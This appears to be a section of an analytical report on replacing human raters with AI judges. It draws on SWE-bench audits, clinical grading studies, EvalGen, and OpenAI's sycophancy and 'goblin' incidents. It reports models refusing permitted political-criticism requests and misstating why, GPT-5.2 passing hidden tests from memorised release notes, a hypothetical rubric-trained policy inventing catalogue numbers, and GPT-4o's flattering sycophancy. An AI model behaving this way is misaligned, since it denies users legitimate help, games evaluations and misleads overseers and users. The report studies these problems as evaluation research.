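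Krumdick and colleagues gave AI judges false references and found that, in some cases, a judge recognised the error and graded the response correctly anyway. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) treats this behaviour as a failure, on the grounds that a judge told to grade against a reference should do so whatever it believes. Both views have some merit. A rater who overrules a faulty reference and reports it gives the organisation a chance to fix it. If a judge overrules the reference and nobody reads its reasoning, that one grade is correct but the faulty reference stays in use.

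A similar problem arises in professional advice, where there is no single right answer. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 requests for advice about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo respond to each. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better response in their own field and explained their choices. GPT-4 also judged the responses and explained its choices.

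The judge agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field. The samples are small and the models are old, and the explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called a response "harmful, bad" because it told the person what they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often missed problems like this. It tended to repeat details from the request or the response, and to treat a longer explanation as a clearer one. The psychologists worried that too much information could confuse or frighten a patient.

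The researchers also recruited lay people, who agreed with the judge 80% of the time in both fields. A company that validated its judge against ordinary crowdworkers would have been pleased with that figure. It would also have lost less by replacing crowdworkers than by replacing experts, since people without clinical training may have overlooked the same dangers as the judge.

### When the task itself is broken

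Sometimes no response deserves the label because the task is flawed. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model receives a bug report and the code. A program then runs hidden tests on the model's fix and returns pass or fail, whether or not the tests are fair. In one task, the bug report was about a function that ignored a setting called "copy". To pass the hidden test, a fix had to produce a warning with particular wording, which programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

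For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers examined each task, rated the seriousness of two kinds of fault from 0 to 3, and could describe any other problem in a free-text field. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if even one of the three reported a serious fault, whereas a majority vote would have overruled a lone objector. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, certainly including some good ones, and OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise may come from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

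The developers' stated job was to find faults, and they had a rubric and training for it. The job existed because someone had already noticed the faults, and OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of them.

The screening also missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Those tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark, and the review didn't cover the other 362. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed, basing that partly on the fact that three people had assessed each one.

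OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's later release notes and predicted that the hidden tests would check for it. It then added the parameter and passed. Researchers learned only by reading this reasoning that the model had detected the gap in the description. The model's instructions gave it no way to report a bad task.

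OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July after another audit, which allowed a rare comparison of how people and models find broken tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed every suspicious task. The agent-assisted review classed 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers classed 249. The results differed most on tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

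The agents did well here, and OpenAI concludes that better models are making such flaws easier to find. Some of the 49 extra tasks that the engineers flagged may be false alarms. The engineers also reviewed only tasks that the filter had picked, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed. The agents, however, had instructions and tools to find broken tasks. The result is strong evidence that a model can take over the checking when assigned to it, but it doesn't show how often a model would raise the problem while doing other work.

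A poor fix can pass tests that check too little. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked the software's maintainers to review fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

### What judges do with an option to abstain

If the problem is that a judge must return a label, one solution is to let it decline. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, with ten physicians and nine LLM judges. Both groups marked answers to exam-style medical questions as correct or incorrect, or chose "Abstain" if they lacked the expertise to decide. The full set had 3,800 questions with five answers each.

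The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, whose verdicts were closest to the physicians', never abstained in 19,000 answers. The two smallest judges abstained most often, at 6.4% and 4.2%, but their abstentions had little relation to difficulty, and their verdicts were the least reliable.

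By the usual measure, Gemini 3 Flash was nearly as good as a physician. Its kappa with the physicians' consensus was 0.694, while individual physicians averaged 0.709 against the consensus of their colleagues. Both calculations leave out abstentions, so physicians get no credit for knowing when to abstain, and a judge that always answers is not penalized.

The judges may have been right not to abstain. Unlike a specialist, a model may know something about every branch of medicine, and the study doesn't show that the judges did worse on the answers that physicians declined to mark. The physicians also differed from one another, with some abstaining on more than 40% of answers to the hardest questions and others on less than 8%. The judges were mostly small, cheap models, and the researchers ran them at their lowest reasoning settings.

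The evidence against models is clearer for questions that have no answer, where declining is plainly correct. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models often failed to abstain on such questions, though when models did abstain, they were generally right to. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites work in which large models with too little context tended to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining, although they were still often right from memory. Both findings concern models that answer questions, not models that grade answers, which have the advantage of seeing a candidate answer.

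### Is an unsure judge more likely to be wrong?

Even a judge that never abstains can assign low probabilities to some of its verdicts, and software could pass those items to a person. This helps only if the low-probability verdicts tend to be the wrong ones. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) measured how often they are, using panels of 5 to 17 LLM judges that decide by majority vote. The first two columns below show the panels' error rates on all items and on the half where the judges were most confident.

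| Benchmark | All items | Most confident half | Half with the lowest risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23% | 13% | 6% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19% | 9% | 8% |
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | 34% | 24% | 20% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37% | 38% | 24% |

On exam questions and invented facts, the panel was wrong about half as often when it was confident. On users' preferences, the task closest to RLHF labelling, it was still wrong about a quarter of the time when it was most confident, though some of those errors may be differences of taste. On LLMBar, its error rate was no lower when it was confident, but that test had only 83 items.

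The last column uses the researchers' own risk score, which needs no human labels. It draws on three signals: how undecided the panel is, how poorly each judge's confidence fits what the other judges' verdicts would predict, and how far the verdicts move when researchers swap the order of the answers or change the rubric. The method converts each signal to a percentile between 0 and 1 and combines them:

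risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

An item whose three signals fall at the 90th, 50th and 20th percentiles gets a risk score of 0.66. A plain average would be 0.53, so the formula gives more weight to a single alarming signal. The score beat plain confidence on every benchmark, and a company could use it to decide which items people should read. But a fifth of the verdicts were wrong even in the half of Chatbot Arena that it rated safer.

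Asking a judge how sure it is seems to work less well than calculating its uncertainty. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a GPT-5.6 judge estimated from descriptions how various dice would fall, and the researchers knew the true odds. The judge's stated confidence didn't fall steadily as its errors grew. Escalating the 10% of items with the lowest stated confidence was indistinguishable from escalating items at random, though the estimate was imprecise. Uncertainty calculated from the judge's predictions did track its errors, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.66 for two measures. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), chatbots' accuracy fell on legal cases under modern statutes, while their average stated confidence stayed around 9 out of 10.

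A second model may not catch a confident mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a specialised judging model had made with high confidence. The median verdict of three LLM judges repeated 82 of them.

### What stronger models have changed

Newer AI judges agree much more closely with people, as Gemini 3 Flash did with the physicians. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, found that an AI judge's scores fell within the range of disagreement among human graders. GPT-5.4-mini passed the Alternative Annotator Test against an expert on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by language models, which is the kind of text chatbot raters mostly judge. Across the benchmark, the correlation between judge and human scores for whether the result was correct dropped from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.62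 on model-written ones.

Progress is uneven even on ordinary grading. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, a GPT-5.4 judge gave answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while human raters gave 1.24. Their agreement on the correctness of individual answers was slight, with a kappa of 0.144. The judge and raters gave nearly the same average score for whether answers stuck to the retrieved documents, and they agreed more often on individual answers than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.400.

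The evidence shows much less improvement in abstention, although the strongest current models might do better than the small ones in the medical study. How much an organisation loses also depends on whom it replaces. Li et al. (2025) tested models and crowdworkers on finding the rare low-quality texts that developers especially want to see among mostly good outputs. Both found it difficult, and the models did better overall. By contrast, clinicians and software engineers caught the harmful advice and the unfair tests, and their forms had room to explain what was wrong.

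## Who supplies the norms that the guidelines leave out?

A rater who notices that an item doesn't fit the instructions can often decide how to label it from shared knowledge, such as how a customer assistant ought to speak. If several raters label it differently, their disagreement shows that people don't share a norm for this kind of case. If the case exposes a fault in the guidelines, a rater who reports it helps to revise them. An LLM judge could be good at filling gaps in the guidelines and still never reveal a disagreement or report a fault.

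### Filling gaps from shared knowledge

Longer guidelines don't remove the need for judgement. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts about labelling the camera and sensor data that self-driving systems learn from. One wanted simpler guidelines and said annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages. Another described guidelines that asked for "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining the term, so annotators came to different conclusions. Nobody was sure, for instance, whether someone on a scooter counted. A third pointed out that people can't write explicit guidelines for scenarios they don't know about.

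People fill such gaps better when they know what the labels are for. Someone who knows that the car will use the labels to decide when to brake can interpret "relevant" more easily. According to one machine learning expert, annotators often say they could do better if they knew what the data would train. Many don't know, because the requirements pass through several companies before reaching them. A model may have the advantage here, because whoever writes the judge's prompt can state the purpose in a sentence, and the model can reread all 140 pages for every item.

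A model also brings unwritten norms, learned from its training text and from earlier human feedback, but they may not be the norms of the people affected. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. In the studies it cites, annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. People inside a region often called a depiction of it harmfully exaggerated when outsiders thought it representative. Automated evaluations tended to favour the perspective of managers over that of victims, and language models underestimated subtle ableist remarks that community members flagged. The review argues for preserving disagreement, and many of the models in these studies are older than today's.

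Human raters don't always apply their own norms either. The review describes workers who set aside their own views and guess what the client wants, because they risk losing pay if the client rejects an answer. An LLM judge with the client's policy in its prompt might guess just as well.

### Norms that nobody asked for

A model may also apply norms that its users never chose. The Oversight Board, an independent body of experts that rules on Meta's content decisions, published an example in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). It asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of these requests when the target was in a country that permits such criticism, and 34% when it was in a country that restricts it. The Board sorted countries using ratings from Freedom House,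 a non-governmental organisation. It sent the requests from Australia to servers mostly in the United States, so the restrictive laws didn't apply where the user was.

When Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, it cited the country's laws against insulting the monarch. Some models claimed a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are not reliable accounts of why a model refused. It couldn't determine the cause, which might be the training data, an interaction between several alignment methods, or deliberate restrictions.

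The Board also asked for opinions, and refusal rates on these questions did not differ significantly. When models answered, they were more likely to say that people should support permissive governments, and also more likely to say that people should not protest against restrictive ones. The advice against protesting may be sensible, since models often cited the danger to the protester.

The Board tested whether the models would write criticism, not whether they would remove criticism written by others, and it used only a small number of prompts. A model that won't write a flyer might still leave an identical one up. A platform could find out by giving its judge identically worded posts about the Thai and British kings and comparing how often it removes them. The check is easy to run, but somebody has to suspect the problem first. Human moderators have political norms too, along with knowledge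 of local language and politics. If they come from different backgrounds, some of them will probably object to a rule that protects one king more than another.

### What a split vote records

Suppose ten raters compare two replies to a request for a joke about religion. Six prefer reply A, the bolder joke, and four prefer reply B. On a second pair, all ten prefer A. A majority vote returns A both times, and so does a judge that always agrees with the majority, so neither result shows that the raters disagreed about the norm in the first case but not in the second.

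Munir and colleagues argue that majority voting silences minority views, particularly about toxicity and safety, where no answer is right for everyone. The usual measures of agreement make this worse, because a project can improve its score by dropping the raters who dissent. In one study they cite, changing who sat on a hypothetical jury changed 14% of decisions about toxic content. In another, disagreement about hate speech in a conflict zone reached 71%, and local experts who knew the context had to resolve it through discussion.

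Some disagreement is just error. A tired rater may misread the question, or one annotator may call a vehicle a van and another call it a truck because nobody told them where the boundary lies. One expert in the perception interviews considered consensus essential for accuracy, which is reasonable for labeling vehicles. A split vote alone doesn't show whether the raters were careless, the guideline was vague or their values differed. The raters' reasons can, and the review describes methods that collect a justification with each label or have annotators discuss their differences. Both take more of the raters' time.

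The formula that turns preferences into reward scores shows how much of a split can survive in training. If a share p of raters prefers A, the gap between the scores that fits their choices is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 60–40 split in preferences gives a gap of 0.41 between the two reward scores, and a 95–5 split gives 2.94. If a judge picks A every time, no finite gap fits, and training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it. The reward model then scores a contested preference as if it were settled.

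Developers can avoid this extreme by using the judge's probabilities as labels, as Anthropic's and Google's researchers did. A label of 0.6 to 0.4 produces the same gap as a six-to-four split among ten raters. But the probability measures how undecided the model is, and a model can be nearly certain about a joke that divides people evenly. Running the judge ten times only draws more samples from the same model. A developer could instead ask the model to play ten different people, but Munir and colleagues report that such simulations often produce caricatures that diverge from real people's judgements.

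RLHF also discards most of the split in its last step, when developers train the policy against the reward model. In theory, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58. A chatbot that told both jokes equally often before this step would tell the bolder one almost every time afterward, although four people in ten preferred the other.

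With human raters, though, the company can keep the individual labels, whereas a single verdict from an AI judge leaves no such record. Someone can later use the labels to find out who the four were and perhaps let users choose how bold they want the jokes to be.

Having a person check the judge's verdicts recovers only part of this information. Munir and colleagues report that workers who see a plausible machine suggestion are more likely to confirm it than to do the extra work of disagreeing. An organisation that wants to know where people differ therefore needs some of them to label items before seeing the model's answer.

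### Finding the criteria by grading

Raters also discover what they want while they work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this when they tested EvalGen, a tool for developers who want to check a language model's outputs automatically. The tool works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt that the developer is testing and suggests criteria, such as a word limit. The developer can edit them, delete them or add others.
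2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks that return pass or fail. Each check is either a short program or a prompt for an LLM judge.
3. While the tool runs these checks, the developer grades some outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the grades, and a report card shows how well the whole set does.

The match depends on coverage (c), the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and the false failure rate (f), the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail. EvalGen combines the two in a harmonic mean, which is high only if both parts are good:

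alignment = 2c(1 − f) / (c + 1 − f)

In a trial on product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones, for an alignment of 66%. An earlier tool that chose its own criteria wrongly failed the same share of good outputs but caught only 49% of the bad ones, for an alignment of 54%. It also needed nine checks, while EvalGen used four. On a medical task the two tools tied. The same researchers picked EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs, which may make the human-chosen criteria look better than they are.

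The main finding came from nine practitioners who had built products with language models. Each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. In their task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to find up to three well-known entities in each of 100 tweets and describe each in one sentence, without extracting hashtags as entities. Eight practitioners were pleasantly surprised by the criteria GPT-4 suggested, so a model can help people get started.

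But the participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, and they found out what their criteria were by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift and saw two kinds, both in the same five participants. These participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants had at first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this of only most entities. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another said while trying to decide what to do about hashtags.

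The hashtag rule shows what a written criterion can leave out. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to ignore Nike, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same program, which looked for the "#" character. This suited the second participant but not the first, and further grading wouldn't have helped, because every candidate check used the same interpretation. A stronger model would not necessarily have solved this, since the first participant worked out the stricter rule only after grading several outputs and couldn't have stated it at the start.

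One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, only to be consistent with earlier grades. Grading this way makes the labels look more reliable but leaves a faulty criterion in place. Participants' ratings of how well the final checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and averaged 3.8.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely. They compare their participants to teachers who adjust a marking scheme as they read more students' work. If criteria depend on the outputs, any change to the model or the prompt may change them again. Their evidence is thin, however. No session lasted much more than an hour, and only three participants either reopened the tool to revise their criteria or stopped because they were satisfied or tired. We don't know whether the same people would still be changing their minds after a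 week of grading.

### Have the graders learned, or got used to the mistakes?

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay people who had used nutrition or maths teaching services, and five language models to write criteria for answers in one of those fields. Everyone wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised them after reading three answers from different models. In interpreting their results, the researchers caution that a grader who relaxes "every" to "most" may have learned that the strict rule was unreasonable, or may just have got used to the model's mistakes.

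The experts contributed a good deal before they saw any answers. One dietitian specified that a recommended cereal should contain less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. After reading the answers, both experts and lay people added criteria about what was missing or wrong. When one answer about weight loss recommended potentially harmful diets, a dietitian added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet and carb cycling.

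The language models did not add corrective criteria like these. Their criteria mostly described what the answers already contained, and sometimes contradicted those of the experts. One model's criteria required the response to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted left out. When the task was to give a pupil a hint, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step, while a model's criteria called for a breakdown of the next steps. The models, which included GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all date from 2024 or earlier and had minimal instructions, so newer ones with better instructions might do more.

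People also changed their criteria to reflect the answers they had read. One answer opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, and a dietitian then added that a response should give its verdict right away. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely to handle new ones. They ask how much of the change is genuine and how much is a reaction to three particular answers, but their study can't separate the two. It also didn't test whether either set of criteria leads to more reliable scores.

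Applying the revised criteria to different outputs could help show whether a team has learned something general or overfit to the outputs it saw. The ban on paleo diets makes sense for any model's weight-loss advice, but the rule that most entities should be proper nouns mainly accommodates GPT-3.5 Turbo's limitations. A developer who switched to a better model would presumably go back to requiring that every entity be a proper noun. A team could also ask colleagues who haven't seen the outputs whether they would accept the revised criteria.

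The two studies give different advice about when to set criteria. Szymanski and colleagues want experts to set them before seeing any outputs and, if there is money for it, to return later for a slow review. In the EvalGen study, one participant who hadn't graded first said that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. A team can do both if it writes down its criteria, grades some outputs, revises the criteria, and keeps the old version next to the new one so that anyone can see which criteria have become looser and ask why.

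### Telling someone that the guideline is wrong

EvalGen's users were revising their own criteria, but raters usually apply criteria that someone else wrote, so a rater who finds a fault in them has to reach the person who can fix it. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes about a year's work at IBM with two groups of annotators. The annotators held conversations with a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents, marked which passages were relevant, and corrected the chatbot's answers. Seven worked inside the company and could reach the researchers by instant message and video call. Another 40 worked for an outside annotation firm and could communicate with the researchers only through an intermediary.

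The inside group told the researchers what was confusing, and the researchers used this feedback to improve the guidelines and the outside group's video tutorials. The outside group sent no feedback on the tutorials, but that didn't mean the instructions were clear to them. In the early phases, many of the faults in their finished conversations matched difficulties the inside group had already reported, such as how to make each turn draw on different passages.

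In a later review, 87% of the inside group's conversations passed, compared with 69% of the outside group's, even though the outside firm had already rejected 309 of its 800. The gap can't be attributed to communication alone, because the inside annotators generally had more experience and earned an hourly wage, while the outside ones were paid only for accepted conversations. The inside annotators also did the reviewing. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled study, and they don't measure how much the revised guidelines helped.

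The perception experts described similar problems. They often mentioned the lack of a feedback loop, which was among their most common complaints, and one quality expert said teams could not adjust their approach during annotation, so mistakes got repeated. Yet an expert at an annotation company said its staff frequently revised the guidelines that clients sent. Saeeda and colleagues spoke mainly to engineers, researchers and quality specialists, so their interviews reflect managers' views of the problem better than annotators' views.

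An organisation that never hears from its annotators loses little help with its guidelines when it replaces them. IBM's researchers, by contrast, would have lost the reports from their seven colleagues, which were the main source of improvements to everyone else's instructions.

### When a fixed rubric becomes the reward

Developers can also use a rubric as the reward in reinforcement learning. An LLM judge checks each answer against the list, and the policy receives a score such as the weighted share of items that the answer meets:

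reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets an item and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the item's weight.

Lambert's ten-item rubric scores answers to a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts. During training, the policy might start inventing catalogue numbers that make its suggestions sound authentic. If early answers contained no catalogue numbers, whoever wrote the rubric probably had no reason to mention them. An answer with five invented numbers can then meet all ten items and earn the full reward of 1. If the numbers also make the judge more likely to rate the writing as engaging, training will produce more of them.

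A person grading these answers by hand would eventually look up a number, find that it was false, and add an eleventh item to the rubric. This is the first kind of drift that Shankar and colleagues observed, and here it would be useful. In training against a fixed rubric, nobody has to read the answers, so nobody discovers the missing criterion. This is an inference from the EvalGen study, which examined evaluation, not training.

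Developers can restore the loop by stopping periodically to read a sample of recent answers and revise the rubric. However, scores from before and after a revision aren't comparable, and the policy has already learned from the old rubric. If every prompt has its own rubric, the work also multiplies, because an item missing from one may be missing from thousands of others.

One advantage of a fixed rubric is that it holds the last answer to the same standard as the first, while a person's standards can drift. If human graders get used to a fault and stop marking it down, they reward the policy for having lowered their standards. Revising the rubric on a schedule, with a written reason for each change, would keep most of the protection against drift and still let people add what they have learned.

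### Can AI annotators write the guidelines?

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can take over much of the revising. The researchers wanted to find conversations in which a chatbot had failed but the user gave no sign of it, for instance because they believed a confident wrong answer. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labelled 1,000 conversations in repeated rounds. After each round, the models examined where their labels disagreed and refined their approach to make the concepts clearer. The researchers studied the results and told the models which strategies to try next.

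The table shows how often the two models agreed on a sample of 10,000 conversations, depending on what they read before labelling.

| What the models read | Agreement on whether the chatbot failed, and how visibly | Agreement on the type of hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 86% | 84% |
| A short report of tags | 94% | 94% |
| Both | 91% | 90% |

They adopted the second version, in which the models disagreed on only 6% of cases. To produce the report, three models (the two annotators and Claude Sonnet 4.6) tagged each turn of the conversation with signals such as the user expressing frustration. The annotators then worked from a summary of these tags without seeing the conversation.

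This is a success at a task people would find very hard. The conversations included difficult code, several languages and obscure popular culture, and Potts and Sudhof say that a person may need to do extensive research to review even one thoroughly. But the 6% measures how often one model disagreed with another, not how often either was wrong. The models agreed most when both read the same summary, and less when they could also see the conversation. Some of the disagreement that disappeared may have been about details the tags didn't capture. This was acceptable for the researchers, because they wanted to study broad patterns and not individual conversations. It would be less acceptable for a company that needs to spot one strange case.

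The procedure also aimed at consensus from the start. The two models treated their differences as a sign that the concepts needed clarifying. That is often right, but they would have treated a difference in values the same way, so their revisions to the guidelines leave little record of contested norms.

The human supervisors still supplied most of the norms. They read conversations separately, then both reviewed the same 100 to settle the main failures and their definitions. Labels suggested by an earlier Claude model guided this reading, from which the supervisors drew up the eight types of hidden failure that the models later applied. They also judged that the first results weren't good enough, chose which strategies to try, and decided when the agreement was high enough to stop.

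Some of these choices are debatable. The most common type, called "the walkaway", covers conversations that end abruptly and without explanation. A user who got what they wanted may also leave this way, so someone has to decide when leaving counts as a sign of failure. The two models could apply a definition consistently to thousands of conversations and agree just as often even if it were too broad.

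Two people and a few models did work that might once have taken a large team of annotators, and the labels then covered 100,000 conversations. An organisation that copies this arrangement can keep people in charge of the norms at a modest cost, but the norms will be those of two people, without a large team to tell them when a definition doesn't work.

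## Who notices that the model has changed?

Potts and Sudhof's models labelled a fixed set of conversations, but developers keep retraining and updating a chatbot that is in use. A habit can grow from one version to the next without anyone having asked for it. To notice this drift, someone has to compare many answers from different times, which a judge that scores one answer at a time does not do.

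For example, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7% in the stable version. A table is often a sensible way to set out an answer, so a judge could reasonably give each of those answers full marks. A person who read 200 answers from each version would see one or two tables from the stable version and about 28 from the preview, and would probably mention the change.

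People are worse at noticing rare habits. Suppose a chatbot uses an odd word in one answer in 10,000, and the rate nearly triples. A rater who reads 200 answers a week would still see it only about three times a year. Software can count the word exactly, but somebody has to choose which word to count. People can also get used to a habit as it grows, much as graders may relax their criteria.

Averaging the judge's scores doesn't solve the problem. The average changes only if the judge rewards or penalizes the habit, and if it rewards the habit, the drift looks like an improvement.

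### The update that "felt" slightly off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had run offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) and safety tests, then an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

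Before each launch, OpenAI staff who know those guidelines well spend time talking to the new model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of the staff who tested this model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give the testers more credit in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The two accounts may be compatible if the Slack discussion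 never reached the formal test results, but they differ on whether the testers felt vaguely uneasy or correctly diagnosed the problem. In both accounts, the company launched the update because the numbers were good, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

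The previous version was a poor baseline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. In March, Altman had received a rush of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Comparing the new version only with the one before it would have measured the last step of the drift and missed the earlier ones.

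Human feedback also helped cause the failure. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that the company had trained a reward model to predict these ratings and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. Lambert also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. If so, a hired rater reading a stranger's conversation has an advantage, because the flattery is aimed at somebody else. But some hired raters judge replies to their own messages, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022.

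The case gives little evidence about whether hired raters would have done better than an AI judge. The employees who sensed the problem specialised in the model's behaviour, and their warning could not stop the launch. We also don't know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Lambert points out that models that feel odd are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them, so a company that held back every such model might release very little. OpenAI has since promised to block launches when qualitative signals point to behaviour problems, even if A/B tests look good, and to include sycophancy tests in its launch process.

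### The goblins

The next case involved a much less harmful habit, and OpenAI traced it in more detail. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

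A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time the company checked where the creatures appeared and found them mostly in conversations where the user had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. By these figures, mentions of goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

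OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers with the creature words. Developers had applied this reward only in the Nerdy condition, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion outside it. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because developers reused the model's own answers as examples in later training.

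OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training. When employees tried it in Codex, they noticed the goblins at once, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The programmer Simon Willison quoted that instruction publicly on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction also covered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons (Willison, 2026).

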